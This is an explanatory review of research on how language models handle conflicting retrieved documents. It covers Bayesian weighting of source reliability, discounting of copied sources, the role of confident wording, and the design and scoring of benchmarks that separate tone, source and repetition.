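# How language models weigh confident wording against source reliability when documents conflict

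## Conflicting documents and what correct weighting would mean

A large language model stores much of its information in its parameters, the numbers that training adjusts. This information has gaps and a cut-off date, and a model that relies on it alone will sometimes make facts up. The usual remedy is retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), in which a search system retrieves passages for the model to use before it answers. The search modes of ChatGPT, Gemini and Claude work this way.

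First, the search system uses the user's question to pick out a small set of passages from the web or a private collection. Then software puts those passages into the prompt next to the question, and the model writes its answer.

The first stage selects for relevance. In *DRAGged into Conflicts*, a Google Research study, Cattan, Jacovi and colleagues (2025) collected about nine Google results per question. Their program cut each page into overlapping windows of 512 tokens (words or pieces of words), converted the question and every window into lists of numbers, and kept the window whose numbers best matched the question's. Google's ranking pushes down some bad pages, but the matching step doesn't measure whether a page is right. Two passages can therefore match the question equally well but answer it differently, and the model then has to handle the conflict.

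Documents often conflict, even on simple questions. Liu, Ning and colleagues (2024), in *Open Domain Question Answering with Conflicting Contexts*, took 1,510 factual questions that earlier annotators had marked as unambiguous, searched Google for each, and paid people to read up to ten results per question. About 25% of the questions had conflicting results, and 10% had three or more different answers. A search for the date of Kendrick Lamar's first album turned up July 2011, June 2003 and the end of the 2010s. The 25% figure is rough because only one annotator read each question's results and the definition of conflict is loose. Results count as conflicting if a reader who saw each of them alone would give different answers.

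### Why the passages disagree

Cattan and colleagues had experts sort 458 search questions by why the documents disagreed, if they did, and proposed a suitable response for each category. The experts found no conflict in 161 cases. The other 297 divide as follows.

| Why the passages disagree | Example | Suitable response | Questions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Several answers are right | What does "CI" mean in the police? (confidential informant, or circle inspector) | Combine the answers | 115 |
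| Opinion or research is divided | Is fasting beneficial for people with diabetes? | Set out the views neutrally | 115 |
| Some passages are out of date | How many countries have recognised same-sex marriage? (35, 37 or 38) | Prefer the newest figure | 62 |
| Some passages are false | When did season 5 of *Prison Break* come out? | Disregard the false passage | 5 |

Ambiguity accounts for much of the first row. *Diversity is Not Ambiguity* (2026) gives the example of "capital of Georgia", where Tbilisi and Atlanta are both correct because the question could mean the country or the state. Missing context can also make compatible answers seem to conflict. Google's snippets for "When did Toyota first come?" gave 1933, 1937 and 1955, but in the full articles those years referred to different things, such as a company division or a first car.

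The last row groups honest errors with deliberate falsehoods. The wrong *Prison Break* passage gave the release date as 30 May 2017, the day the season ended, so somebody probably misread a table. A planted falsehood can look exactly the same in the prompt. But someone who wants a false claim believed can put it on several sites and choose the wording for effect, while an honest error is usually neither spread across sites nor worded to persuade.

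Only five of the 458 questions fell in the misinformation row. Cattan and colleagues suspect that real misinformation seldom reaches the top ten search results. But they caution that they picked their questions from existing collections, so the counts do not show how common each type of conflict is in ordinary searches.

Weighing sources by reliability is the right response to only some of these conflicts. A model that picked the more reliable of two sources on the capital of Georgia would be making a mistake. The standard set out below is for questions with one right answer, which in this collection means the out-of-date and false rows, 67 of the 297 conflicts. (Reliability surely matters for divided research too, but there the output should be a weighted summary and not a pick.)

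Telling the cases apart is itself hard. Khatri, Kapoor and colleagues (2026), in *Do We Need an LLM to Know Why Sources Conflict?*, reran the sorting task in October 2026 on 406 of the same questions. Gemini 3.8 Flash, the best model they tried, named the type of conflict correctly 70% of the time. Cattan and colleagues had found that giving a model the correct type raised the share of suitable responses by about 24 percentage points.

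### Documents against documents, and documents against memory

Passages can conflict with what the model learned in training as well as with each other. *Task Matters* (2025) uses a division from a 2024 survey by Xu and colleagues, which separates three kinds of conflict: between the prompt and the model's memory, among retrieved passages, and within the memory itself, where a model holds inconsistent beliefs. The third kind plays little part in what follows. *Conflicts in Texts* (2025) points out that the first kind often arises simply because the world changed after training and the passage is newer.

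The two remaining kinds of conflict need different experiments, and a result about one is weak evidence about the other. In a conflict with memory, the passage contradicts the model's prior, meaning the answer or probability it would have given before seeing the passage. The prior has no source label, and its strength varies from question to question. A model that sticks to its prior may be wrongly discounting the passage, or the prior may be correct. In a conflict between documents, both claims are in the prompt, where an experimenter can change their labels, wording and order. Memory can still affect the result if the model knows the answer. Schuster, Gautam and Markert (2026), in *Whose Facts Win?*, removed that possibility by asking about invented people, places and organisations.

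### How far one source should move an answer

What would a model do if it weighed sources correctly? Probability theory has a definite answer, given some assumptions.

Take a question with two possible answers, X and Y. Before reading anything, the model gives X a probability p. Then a source states X. Let r be the source's reliability: how often its claims of this kind are true, estimated independently of how it words them. If X is the truth, the source states X with probability r. If Y is the truth, the source states X only by mistake, with probability 1 − r. (This assumes that the source errs equally often whichever answer is true.) Bayes' rule multiplies the prior probability of each answer by the probability of the evidence under that answer. Dividing the result for X by the result for Y gives the odds:

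odds of X after the report = p/(1 − p) × r/(1 − r)

Taking logarithms turns the product into a sum. The log-odds of a claim is the logarithm of the ratio between its probability and the probability of its denial, so

posterior log-odds = prior log-odds + log(r/(1 − r))

The second term is the source's entire weight. A source that is right half the time adds log(1), which is zero, so a model should ignore it. A source that is right less than half the time adds a negative number, so its endorsement of X is evidence for Y. In natural logarithms, a source that is right 70% of the time adds 0.85, and one that is right 90% of the time adds 2.20. The 90% source adds more than twice as much, although its accuracy is only 20 percentage points higher, because it makes a third as many mistakes.

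With more options, a wrong source has more ways to be wrong. Guo, Pabbaraju and colleagues (2026), in *How Much Do You Trust A Dog?*, work out the case of four-option multiple-choice questions. If the source spreads its mistakes evenly over the three wrong options, it names any particular wrong one with probability (1 − r)/3, and the weight becomes

log(3r/(1 − r))

This weight is zero at r = 25%, the accuracy of blind guessing, and negative below that. The formula uses the model's answer without the hint as its prior and assumes that the model accepts the stated accuracy. With n wrong options, the weight is log(nr/(1 − r)), which Dong, Berti-Equille and Srivastava (2015) derived in *Data Fusion* for databases that merge conflicting records. The number of options can change the sign. A source that is right 40% of the time is evidence against what it states on a two-option question, but evidence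 for it on a four-option question.

When several sources report independently, their weights add. Suppose X and Y start out equally likely, a source that is right 90% of the time states X, and another that is right 70% of the time states Y. The log-odds of X are 2.20 − 0.85 = 1.35, which is a probability of 0.79. The model should answer X, and a calibrated model, whose stated probabilities match how often it is right, would state about 79% confidence.

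### Copies

Now suppose the 70% source's article appears on three websites. If a model treats the three copies as independent, the log-odds of X become 2.20 − 3 × 0.85 = −0.34. The probability of X falls to 0.41 and the answer changes to Y, although the copies add no new evidence.

The same arithmetic is correct if the three 70% sources each checked the matter independently. Together they then outweigh the one 90% source, and 0.41 is the right number. So it would be wrong to train a model to disregard agreement. The weight it gives to agreement should depend on whether the sources reached it independently.

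More options make the error worse. On a four-option question, with the same two sources, X has a probability of 0.75. Count the weaker source three times and X drops to 0.07. The reason is that independent sources seldom hit on the same wrong answer out of three, so under the independence assumption their agreement looks like very strong evidence. (Real mistakes do cluster, since people share misconceptions, and the even-spread assumption therefore exaggerates what agreement is worth even among sources that never copied.)

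Dong and colleagues turned this point into a method for detecting copying. Accurate sources will share many true statements even when they work independently, so shared false statements are much stronger evidence of copying. In their example, five databases list the employers of five researchers. Only the first is right throughout, and the fourth and fifth copy from the third. A majority vote over all five databases gives the wrong employer for three researchers. A vote over only the first three gets four employers right and ties on the other. Giving the more accurate database more weight breaks the tie correctly.

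Their remedy keeps only what they call the "independent fraction" of each vote. It adds sources one at a time and counts each in proportion to the probability that it did not copy the claim from any source already counted. A pure copy adds nothing, which puts X back at 0.79 in the example above. If the three sites certainly copy from one another but take only 80% of their claims that way, they amount to 1 + 0.2 + 0.04 = 1.24 votes, and X stands at 0.76.

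Dong and colleagues tried this on 24,364 listings from 877 online bookstores, aiming to recover each book's author list. They checked the results against the covers of 100 books. Majority voting got 71% right. Weighting the stores by estimated accuracy got 79%, discounting copies without weighting by accuracy got 83%, and doing both got 87%. At least in this market, accounting for copying helped more than accounting for accuracy. A vote among only the ten most copied stores got 58%, so being widely copied was no sign of quality.

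These were tidy records, and no language model was involved, but the case shows that a program can compute the Bayesian standard from real, messy sources. The difficulty is estimating r, which the program isn't given. Dong and colleagues had to estimate the accuracy of each source from the probability of its claims, and the probability of each claim from the accuracy of its sources, repeating both steps until the estimates converged.

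### When confident wording is evidence

The formula has no term for tone, which is a mistake when tone carries information. For example, a careful doctor who writes "certainly" in one report and "possibly" in the next is telling the reader that she is more confident in the first conclusion.

Bayes' rule can account for confident wording. If a writer uses confident wording for a share a of their true claims and a share b of their false ones, it adds log(a/b) to the log-odds that a claim is true, on top of the weight for the writer's overall reliability. Suppose a writer is right 80% of the time and sounds confident in 75% of true claims and 25% of false ones. Their confident claims are true 92% of the time, and their hedged ones 57%. If the same writer sounded confident about everything, a would equal b, the extra term would be zero, and each claim would have an 80% chance of being true. Confident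 wording therefore supports a claim only to the extent that the writer uses it more often for true claims than for false ones, and a reader needs some record of the writer's accuracy to know whether they do.

In machine-written text, wording has been a poor guide to the model's confidence. Liu and Cohan (2026), in *Can LLMs Use Linguistic Uncertainty Markers to Reliably Reflect Intrinsic Confidence?*, tested whether each language model uses phrases such as "I think" or "it is likely" consistently. This is easier than having to use them to mean what people mean by them. They tested 13 models on 11 sets of questions. The newest model was Gemini 3.1 Pro, which is older than the strongest models of December 2026. To estimate how sure a model was of a sentence, they had it answer the same question repeatedly and counted how many of the new answers contradicted the sentence. They then averaged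 these scores for each phrase the model used.

Within a set of questions, the typical spread of the phrases' averages was only 8% to 29% of their mean, depending on the model, although the confidence behind single sentences generally ranged from 0 to 1. The meaning of a phrase also shifted with the subject. For GPT-5, a phrase's average on one part of a question set predicted the confidence behind later uses with an error of 0.11 on the same set and 0.26 on a different one. Most models ranked their phrases in a fairly consistent order from set to set, but much of that consistency came from the contrast between hedged and unhedged sentences. For Qwen3-32B, the correlation between rankings fell from 0.88 to 0.27 when Liu and Cohan left out the unhedged sentences. Larger models were more consistent but no better at distinguishing levels of confidence.

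Whether a model hedged gives some information about how consistent its answers are, but which hedge it used gives very little. The link between wording and truth may be weaker still, because a model can give the same wrong answer every time it is asked. A model reading a retrieved page also usually cannot determine who or what wrote it, or under what instructions. Someone planting a false claim will deliberately word it confidently, which makes b at least as large as a. For a page of unknown origin, treating log(a/b) as roughly zero seems the sensible default.

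### Three axioms, and what users think of them

Testing a model against the Bayesian standard requires known reliabilities and measured probabilities. In *Information Discernment in Large Language Models*, Ashkinaze, Kurek and colleagues (2026) proposed three looser requirements. They studied conflicts between a source and the model's memory, in which the model answers a numerical question, is told that a named source gave a different number, and answers again.

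- Source discernment: the model should change its answer more for a more reliable source than for a less reliable one.
- Truth discernment: the model should change its answer more when the claim would bring it closer to the truth than when it would not.
- Correct defense: a model whose first answer was correct should keep it when a source contradicts it.

Source discernment follows from the formula, because log(r/(1 − r)) grows with r. The other two axioms depend on whether the model's final answer is correct, so a model that weighs its evidence perfectly can still violate them. Suppose a model gives the right answer a probability of 0.6, and a source that is right 90% of the time contradicts it. Bayes' rule lowers the probability of the right answer to 0.14, so the model should switch. It then violates the third axiom because the source happened to be wrong, even though its own reasoning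 was sound. Over thousands of questions such cases should be the exception, provided that the reliable sources really are reliable. The two axioms are therefore fair measures of how much harm outside claims do, but poor guides to whether any single change of mind was justified.

Ashkinaze and colleagues also asked whether users want these things. They surveyed 299 people in the United States who had used a chatbot, recruited online to match the population on age and sex. Each participant read a plain description and an example of every axiom, then rated it from 1 to 9. The share who agreed, meaning a rating above the midpoint, was 93% for source discernment, 93% for truth discernment and 84% for correct defense. Large majorities also expected to trust a chatbot less if it broke the rule: 83%, 88% and 74% in the same order. (The first run had a small wording flaw in its source example. In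 the second run alone, agreement with source discernment was 96%.)

This result was to be expected, because the survey's examples gave respondents the right answer. In one, they were told that New York has 62 counties, that the chatbot had said 62 and that a source said 72, and were asked whether the chatbot should switch. The survey is better evidence on the lower figure, which suggests that a minority see some value in a chatbot that yields to outside sources even when it started out right. People use other criteria when they aren't told the right answer. The annotators whom Liu and colleagues paid to settle conflicting search results most often justified their choice by saying that most of the pages gave that answer, and less often by citing the source's trustworthiness. Relying on the majority in this way fails when the pages are copies of the same article.

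### Whether sources can have a ranking at all

All of this assumes that a source has a single level of reliability, which can be disputed. Schuster and colleagues write that there is no "perfect, context-free source hierarchy" to which developers should align models. They think trust in institutions is generally good, but note that lobbyists can capture an institution and that a marginalised individual can be more credible than the official view on race or gender. Expertise can also make a private person more credible than a newspaper, which would normally rank higher. In a 1951 experiment, American participants found the physicist J. Robert Oppenheimer more credible on atomic submarines than the Soviet newspaper *Pravda*.

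The formula does not require a ranking of sources. Its r is the probability that a source is right about a particular kind of claim, so the same source can have one value for drug doses and another for film releases. In the bookstore data, Powell's Books, one of the most copied stores, had an estimated accuracy of 0.55 on a task where one missing co-author counted as an error. That score is a reason to doubt its author lists but not its prices.

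Scoring sources separately by claim type requires more data, because each division leaves fewer checked claims in each type. With 100 checked claims, an estimate of 90% has a standard error of three percentage points. With ten, the standard error is more than nine points, which makes it hard to distinguish a source with a weight of 2.20 from one with a weight of 1.39. Ashkinaze and colleagues say that Drugs.com deserves more credit on drugs than on films, but that ratings by source and claim type do not exist at scale. They therefore used only news sites, which cover many subjects, and gave each site one score.

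Finer categories also answer only part of the objection. An institution's record on neutral questions will overstate its reliability on questions in which it has an interest, so a careful estimate would have to treat its claims on those questions as a separate category. Someone must then decide which of those claims were true. If the only record to check them against is the institution's own, the estimate will inherit the institution's errors.

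## Building a test that separates wording, source and repetition

We can learn very little from a model's answer to one conflict. Suppose the prompt begins with a confidently worded page from a government site, and the model's answer matches that page. The wording, the source, the position or the model's own memory could each explain the answer, so a test has to vary one of them while holding the others fixed.

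Published tests follow roughly the same steps. The researchers pick questions, make or collect passages that answer them differently, and change one feature of a passage while leaving the rest alone. They then set a format for the model's answers so that a program can read them, turn the answers into a score, and run controls to check whether something other than that feature could have produced the score.

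### Real pages or invented facts

*What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?* (Wan, Wallace and Klein, 2024) introduces ConflictingQA, a test built from real web pages. GPT-4 wrote yes-or-no questions on which sources disagree, such as "Are electric cars really green?" Another model rewrote each question as an affirmative and a negative statement, and a program searched Google for both and took up to 20 results for each. The program kept the best-matching 512-token passage from each page, and two models judged whether it supported yes or no. Wan and colleagues discarded passages on which the two models disagreed, along with any whose side the model under test misjudged, so the size of the collection depends on the model being tested. For LLaMA-2 Chat, 238 questions and 2,208 passages remained. ConfRAG, a larger collection with 1,814 questions, also uses real web pages.

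Real pages contain the mix of studies, anecdotes and sales talk that a search system will retrieve, but they differ in many ways at once. A page that cites research may also be longer and closer to the question, so a correlation between citations and success doesn't show that the citations helped. Many of the questions in ConflictingQA also have no settled answer, such as whether humans are fundamentally good or evil. The test can therefore measure what sways a model, but often not whether the model chose correctly. Because Wan and colleagues left out each page's address, date and headings, it tests content and wording and gives little information about named sources.

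Schuster and colleagues started with 373 invented people, places, organisations and other entities, each with a list of attributes, and changed one attribute at a time. They changed numbers by up to 20% and full dates by up to a year, and used a language model to propose alternatives for attributes such as a profession. One of the researchers checked every altered value by hand. This produced 7,440 conflict pairs. In one pair, two sources give different birth dates for a Sarah Kim (15 October 1986 and 14 August 1987) but agree on everything else, including her height and politics. Each version is a table of fields and values, which removes differences in style.

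Sarah Kim is invented, so no model can know her birthday, and the two tables differ only in their source labels and the dates they give. If swapping the labels changes the answer, the labels are responsible. Because a table has no tone, this design can't test confident wording against a good source. Neither date is true, so the test measures preferences and not accuracy. The newspapers and government offices are also invented and have no track record, so a model can only go by the type of source.

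For their test, Learn2Discern, Ashkinaze and colleagues collected 4,248 numerical questions with known answers from existing trivia sets, real search queries, US opinion surveys and World Bank statistics. They multiplied each true answer by 1/3, 1/2, 1, 2 or 3 and attributed the result to one of 132 real news sites. The sites fall into six equal groups, with high or low reliability at three levels of popularity, and the reliability scores come from an index that combines several published ratings. They sampled about 11,000 of the 2.8 million possible combinations. The design attributes the tripled figure to reliable sites as often as to unreliable ones. This separates the effect of the source from the effect of the claim, but within the test a reliable source is no more likely to be right.

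*It's Not What You Say, It's How You Say It* (Du, Wastl et al., 2026) tests how wording affects whether a model follows a false statement or its own memory. Its benchmark, EoBench, puts a statement such as "London is the capital of France" before a question about the same fact. It covers 3,462 facts in 19 phrasings, including "definitely", "might", a formal register, an appeal to an authority and the tone an adult uses with a small child. Because every statement is false, a model that ignored everything it read would get the best possible result, so a test of selective trust also needs true statements.

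### Changing one thing at a time

Wording is hard to change without changing the claim. Wan and colleagues used Claude Instant to rewrite passages to sound extremely confident or more objective while keeping the content the same, but the rewrites sometimes changed the content too. In one "objective" rewrite, a landline that was "probably more secure than a cell phone" became one that "may offer more secure communication", which is calmer but also a weaker claim. The edits also affected how closely passages matched their questions. The longest run of words that a passage shared with its question averaged 2.41 words when the only edit was to add contact details at the end, and 2.17 after the confident rewrite. If the confident version wins less often, this weaker match could be part of the reason.

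Templates avoid this problem. Du and colleagues wrote ten sentence frames for each phrasing and inserted the facts into them, so only the frame changes. But the resulting sentences are short and artificial.

Pradhan and Goley (2026), in *Trust, but Don't Verify*, changed even less. Their model reads a workplace chat in which four sources estimate a number such as customer retention, and then gives its own estimate. The message from one source, an analyst, comes in six versions. The sound version and one of the faulty ones describe the analyst's method in the same words and differ only in the statistics. In the retention example, the faulty version narrows the confidence interval from 72–78% to 74.97–75.03%, which is impossible with 2,400 accounts, and adds an extremely small p-value.

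A source label can also carry an unintended cue, though it seems easier to change. When Schuster and colleagues tested whether models favour newspapers with a large circulation, the large number in the label might have swayed the models regardless of what it meant. So they ran the test again with "Article ID" in place of "circulation". The preference disappeared, which shows that the models had responded to the number's meaning rather than its size.

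For repetition, the difficulty is to separate a claim that appears twice from a claim that two sources support. Schuster and colleagues used three arrangements, each with a government office on the other side:

- Two identical tables, each from a different social media user.
- One table with both users' names in its heading.
- Two identical tables, both from the same user.

In the second arrangement, sources agree without repeating the same text, while the third only repeats text. A model that counts sources should treat the first two alike and give the third no more weight than a single table.

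### Scoring the answers

The answer format determines which scores are possible. Wan and colleagues had their models answer yes or no, and Schuster and colleagues had theirs choose between A and B, so a program can read the answers without interpretation. Ashkinaze and colleagues asked for a number, as did Pradhan and Goley, which also shows how far the model's answer moved.

**Win rate.** This is the score for ConflictingQA. The program pairs a passage with each passage on the other side of the question, in both orders, and counts how often the model's answer agrees with it:

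win rate = prompts in which the answer agrees with the passage / all prompts that contain the passage and an opponent

Pairing a "yes" passage with six "no" passages in both orders makes 12 prompts. If the model answers "yes" to nine of them, the passage's win rate is 75%. That rate depends on the opposing passages, so a mediocre passage can score well if the others are worse. The rate is also noisy when there are few opposing passages. Wan and colleagues required at least five, and for LLaMA-2 Chat only 912 of the 2,208 paragraphs had that many.

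**Source preference score.** Schuster and colleagues don't count answers. They read off the probabilities that the model assigns to the letters A and B, and rescale them to add up to one. The score compares the probability of A when both tables have source labels with its probability when neither has:

source preference score = P(A, with labels) − P(A, without labels)

If the model gives A a probability of 0.62 without labels, and 0.80 when A is labelled as coming from a government office and B from a social media user, the score is 0.18 in favour of the government office. Subtracting the unlabelled probability removes any preference the model already had for A.

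Averaging over both orders doesn't completely remove the effect of position bias, because the same shift in log-odds changes a probability less when it is near 0 or 1. A model that weighs a 90% source against a 70% source exactly as Bayes' rule requires would shift its log-odds by 1.35. If its probability starts at 0.50, it rises to 0.79, giving a score of 0.29. If the model strongly favours whichever table comes first, its probability might start at 0.90 in one order and 0.10 in the other. Its scores would then be 0.07 and 0.20, an average of only 0.14, even though it gives the sources the same weight. Schuster and colleagues found smaller source preferences in models with a stronger position bias (a rank correlation of −0.4), and they describe their estimates as conservative for that reason. Measuring the difference in log-odds instead would avoid the problem.

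**Source Preference Index (SPI).** Pradhan and Goley's score is for numerical estimates. With a for the chosen source's figure, c for the average of the other sources and y for the model's estimate,

SPI = (y − c) / (a − c)

The SPI is 0 if the model stays with the other sources' average and 1 if it adopts the chosen source's figure. In one of Pradhan and Goley's trials, the other three sources averaged about 82%, the analyst gave 49%, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 answered "around 52–55%". Taking the midpoint, 53.5%, gives an SPI of (53.5 − 82) / (49 − 82) = 0.86. A plain average of all four sources would have an SPI of 0.25, so the model gave the analyst about 19 times as much weight as each of the others. Dividing by the gap between the chosen source's figure and the others' average puts retention rates, advertising returns and disease prevalence on one scale.

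The SPI is only comparable between prompts in which the same number of sources agree with the analyst. When other sources agree, their figures move the average c closer to a, which shrinks the gap in the denominator. In the retention example, the gap is 33 points when the analyst is alone and about 10 when two of the other three sources agree. A two-point change in the model's estimate therefore moves the SPI by 0.06 in the first case and 0.19 in the second.

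The **context-following rate** is the score for EoBench. Du and colleagues ask about each fact twice, once with the true answer and once with the false one. If the context says that London is the capital of France, the model follows the context only if it answers "no" to "Is Paris the capital of France?" and "yes" to the same question about London. The opposite pair of answers counts as memory.

context-following rate = context answers / (context answers + memory answers)

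With 420 context answers, 380 memory answers and 200 contradictory pairs, such as "yes" to both, the rate is 420/800, or 52.5%, because it excludes the contradictory pairs. If a new phrasing only confused the model, turning 100 memory answers into contradictory pairs, the rate would rise to 420/700, or 60%, although the model accepted no more false claims than before. Reports should therefore give the share of contradictory pairs next to the rate.

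**Source discernment and related scores.** For Learn2Discern, Ashkinaze and colleagues measure how much the model changes its answer after it is given a source's number, |second answer − first answer|, and compute the rank correlation between that change and the source's reliability score. A correlation of 1 would mean that the model always changes its answer more for the more reliable source, and 0 would mean that reliability makes no difference.

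The matched-pair propensity uses the same changes, but only compares trials with the same question and the same multiple of the true answer:

propensity = share of pairs with the larger change for the more reliable source + half the share of ties

If the reliable source produces the larger change in five of ten pairs, the unreliable one does in two, and three tie, the propensity is 0.5 + 0.15 = 0.65 with each tie counted as half, compared with 0.5 expected by chance.

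Truth discernment replaces the source's reliability with how much closer the claim is to the truth than the model's first answer, |first answer − truth| − |claim − truth|. If the truth is 62 and the model's first answer is 50, this improvement is 12 for a claim of 62 and −50 for a claim of 124. Correct defense is the share of correct first answers that the model keeps after seeing a false claim.

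### Controls

Models often favour a passage because of its place in the prompt, so all the tests that compare two documents show each pair in both orders. Tests also need to control for answer labels, since a model may favour "no" or the letter A whatever the question. Du and colleagues use paired questions, so a model that always says "no" contradicts itself and drops out of the results. Schuster and colleagues replaced the labels A and B with 1 and 2, and 12 of their 13 models still ranked the four source types in the same order.

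When Wan and colleagues looked for features that correlate with a high win rate, they instead balanced their data by keeping equal numbers of convincing and unconvincing passages for each answer to a question. But balancing can discard most of the data. It left 242 passages for LLaMA-2 Chat and only 38 for GPT-4, too few to detect anything except a strong correlation.

Even an edit that adds no information might change a model's answer a little, so Wan and colleagues appended "Thanks for reading!" to passages and compared the effects of their other edits with the effect of that one. They edited only passages that supported "yes", so their results don't show whether the same edits would help a passage that supports "no".

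When a test sets documents against each other, using invented entities prevents the model from answering from memory. Wan and colleagues used real questions and instructed the model to use only the text provided, which is a weaker safeguard because a model may not comply. A test that sets a document against the model's memory needs questions the model can already answer. Du and colleagues first asked each of their 18 models about every fact without the false statement, then dropped the facts that model got wrong. They excluded two models that got less than 10% of the facts right. This filter leaves each model with its own set of facts, and a model that answers more questions correctly keeps more of the obscure ones. A comparison between large and small models therefore partly reflects differences in the facts tested. Scoring the remaining models only on facts they all got right would fix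 that.

Forcing a choice can also make a preference look firmer than it is. When two sources are equally good and there is no other information, the sensible reply is that the question can't be answered yet, but a two-option test doesn't allow that reply. Schuster and colleagues added a third option, "Can't be answered", and ran all six arrangements of tables and options. Use of this option varied widely. On the same conflicts without source labels, Qwen2.5 32B gave it 59% of the probability and OLMo-2 32B gave it 0.2%, a difference that a two-option score would miss.

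Finally, the test must check that models understand the materials and don't already favour one version. Schuster and colleagues confirmed that their models recognised the invented sources as newspapers, offices or people at least 98% of the time and read the tables without error. Without labels, the models chose the altered value in 49% to 54% of cases, so neither version looked more plausible to them.

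### How these tests can mislead

Asking a model which source or passage it trusts takes much less work than running the test, but it can't replace the test. Wan and colleagues showed each model one passage at a time and asked it to rate the passage's credibility from one to five, with examples of a low and a high rating. The ratings had little relation to the win rates. This may be partly because of the question asked, since a credible page can still lose to one that addresses the point more directly.

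Schuster and colleagues asked 13 open-weight models from 2024 and 2025 which of two sources was more credible, without any conflict to resolve, and compared the answers with the models' choices between conflicting tables. Testing 15 contrasts between sources gave 195 cases. In 139 of them, the stated preference went in the same direction as the actual one but was significantly stronger. In 38, about one in five, it went in the opposite direction. Llama-3.1-70B, for example, favoured young people over old ones when their tables conflicted, but old people when asked directly. Asking a model directly therefore usually identifies which source it favours, but often exaggerates the preference.

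Asking models for criticism can also give misleading results. When Pradhan and Goley had six models review statistical claims individually, the models found fault with every claim, including the sound ones. Counting objections would have made all six seem good at catching errors, so Pradhan and Goley counted only the reviews that named the actual flaw.

Numerical scores can mislead too, because source discernment correlates source reliability with the raw change in an answer, which depends mostly on the answer's size. For example, a model might always move 80% of the way towards a reliable source's figure and 20% of the way towards an unreliable one's. If it correctly answers four questions with 8, 62, 5,000 and 1,000,000, and both sources then claim double, its answers change by 6.4, 49.6, 4,000 and 800,000 for the reliable source and by 1.6, 12.4, 1,000 and 200,000 for the unreliable one.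 The model treats each source consistently, yet the rank correlation between change and reliability is only 0.22, because the ranking mainly sorts the questions by size. Dividing each change by the distance between the first answer and the claim gives 0.8 for the reliable source and 0.2 for the unreliable one on every question, which raises the correlation to 1. Ashkinaze and colleagues don't rescale in this way, so their correlations probably understate whatever discernment the models have.

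The propensity avoids this problem because it compares the two changes within each pair, and in the example it is 1. Its weakness is that pairs can tie. If a model ignores both sources in a pair, or adopts both figures outright, the two changes are equal and the pair counts as half. Ties must be common in Learn2Discern, since the models kept their first answer in 48.4% of all trials. Ashkinaze and colleagues also cap the largest and smallest 5% of changes. If they apply the cap across all questions at once, changes on the questions with the largest answers will often become equal, which adds more ties.

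Suppose 80% of pairs tie, the reliable source produces the larger change in 15%, and the unreliable source does in 5%. Counting each tie as half, which is a standard convention, gives a propensity of 0.55. That is close to 0.5, the appropriate score for a model that never responds to the source, even though the reliable source produced the larger change in three quarters of the pairs that didn't tie. A model with no ties would also score 0.55 if the reliable source produced the larger change in 55% of pairs. The share of ties therefore has to appear next to the score, to distinguish a model that seldom responds to the source but usually favors the reliable one when it does from a model that favors the reliable source only slightly more often than the unreliable one.

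### Crossing tone with reliability

None of these designs can show how confident wording and source reliability combine. Du and colleagues vary one dimension at a time, so "definitely" never appears with a reliable or an unreliable source. Schuster and colleagues leave the interaction of style and source to future work. Measuring that interaction requires a factorial design, in which every level of one factor is paired with every level of the other. Pradhan and Goley show that this is practical, with 2,304 combinations of presentation, agreement, conflicts of interest and seniority.

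A minimal version could use Schuster and colleagues' invented entities, with one-sentence passages instead of tables. The first passage is fixed. It gives its answer in neutral wording and comes from a source that has been right 80% of the time. The second passage gives a different answer and has four versions, which combine a source that has been right 90% or 70% of the time with assertive ("was definitely born in 1986") or hedged ("may have been born in 1986") wording. The prompt states both sources' track records. The outcome is the log-odds the model assigns to the second passage's answer.

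The prompt should also state that each source's assertive claims have been right exactly as often as its hedged ones. Tone then carries no information, so the correct log-odds depend only on the track records. They are 2.20 − 1.39 = 0.81 for the 90% source and 0.85 − 1.39 = −0.54 for the 70% source. The table compares these values with those of two made-up models that err in different ways.

| Second passage | Correct weighting | Tone added to reliability | Tone in place of reliability |
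|---|---|---|---|
| 90% source, hedged | 0.81 | 0.81 | 0.81 |
| 90% source, assertive | 0.81 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| 70% source, hedged | −0.54 | −0.54 | −0.54 |
| 70% source, assertive | −0.54 | 0.46 | 1.50 |
| Interaction | 0 | 0 | −1.35 |

The interaction is the effect of assertive wording for the 90% source minus its effect for the 70% source. In the third column, assertive wording adds 1.00 for every source, so the interaction is zero. The model still distinguishes reliable sources from unreliable ones, but a less reliable source can outweigh a better one if its wording is more assertive, as the 70% source does here against the 80% one. In the last column, the model uses the track record when the wording is hedged but treats the sources the same when it is assertive, so the interaction is not zero. A correct model would also have an interaction of zero, so the test has to measure the overall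 effect of tone as well.

The calculation should use log-odds rather than probabilities. For the model in the third column, assertive wording raises the probability of the answer by 0.17 for the 90% source and by 0.24 for the 70% source. This difference looks like an interaction between wording and source, but the wording adds the same amount to the log-odds in both cases.

Testing the four versions on 500 conflict pairs would take 16,000 prompts per model, because each version is run with both passage orders, both orders of the answer options, and each value of the pair in turn in the second passage. The standard error of the interaction would be between about 0.07 and 0.19, depending on how similar the answers within a pair are. That is small enough to distinguish an interaction of 0 from one of −1.35. Testing the three repetition arrangements as well as a single copy would quadruple the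 number of prompts and show whether a second copy helps a confident source more than a cautious one. Many commercial models reason before they answer, and their probabilities aren't available. For those models, the tester can record the chosen answers and estimate the same effects with a logistic regression, which estimates how each factor shifts the log-odds of a choice.

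## Testing whether confident or persuasive wording changes the answer

Most published tests vary only the wording and leave out the source. In an early test from 2024, a confident tone did not make a web page any more persuasive. In later tests, extra certainty also added little, but hedging, which the early test had not tried, made claims less persuasive.

### Rewriting real web pages

Wan and colleagues tested five models from 2023: LLaMA-2 Chat, Vicuna v1.5, WizardLM v1.2, GPT-4 and Claude Instant. They gave each model two web passages with opposite answers to a yes-or-no question, edited one of them, and checked whether the edited passage's win rate changed. A passage's win rate is the share of pairings in which the model's answer agreed with that passage. Six of the edits changed style by making the passage extremely confident, more objective or more technical, or by adding scientific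 references, extra background, or a fake author's name and phone number. Compared with a harmless control edit, these six tended to leave the win rate unchanged or lower it.

Four other edits, which tied the passage more closely to the question, substantially raised the win rate. The simplest added one line before the passage that repeated the question and identified it as the passage's topic, without giving evidence or favoring an answer.

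Wan and colleagues concluded that models rely too heavily on relevance and largely ignore style. The prefix is good evidence for the point about relevance. Some of the other relevance edits are weaker evidence because they also changed the argument. In one, Claude Instant made the answer obvious by adding a sentence that was assertive as well as relevant, such as a statement that producing a bottle of water uses more water than the bottle holds.

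The result on confidence covers only a change from plain to emphatic wording, because web pages mostly state their claims plainly already and no edit made a passage hesitant. The confident rewrites also matched their questions less well than most of the other versions did, and this loss of relevance could have offset a small gain from the tone.

### "Definitely" and "might"

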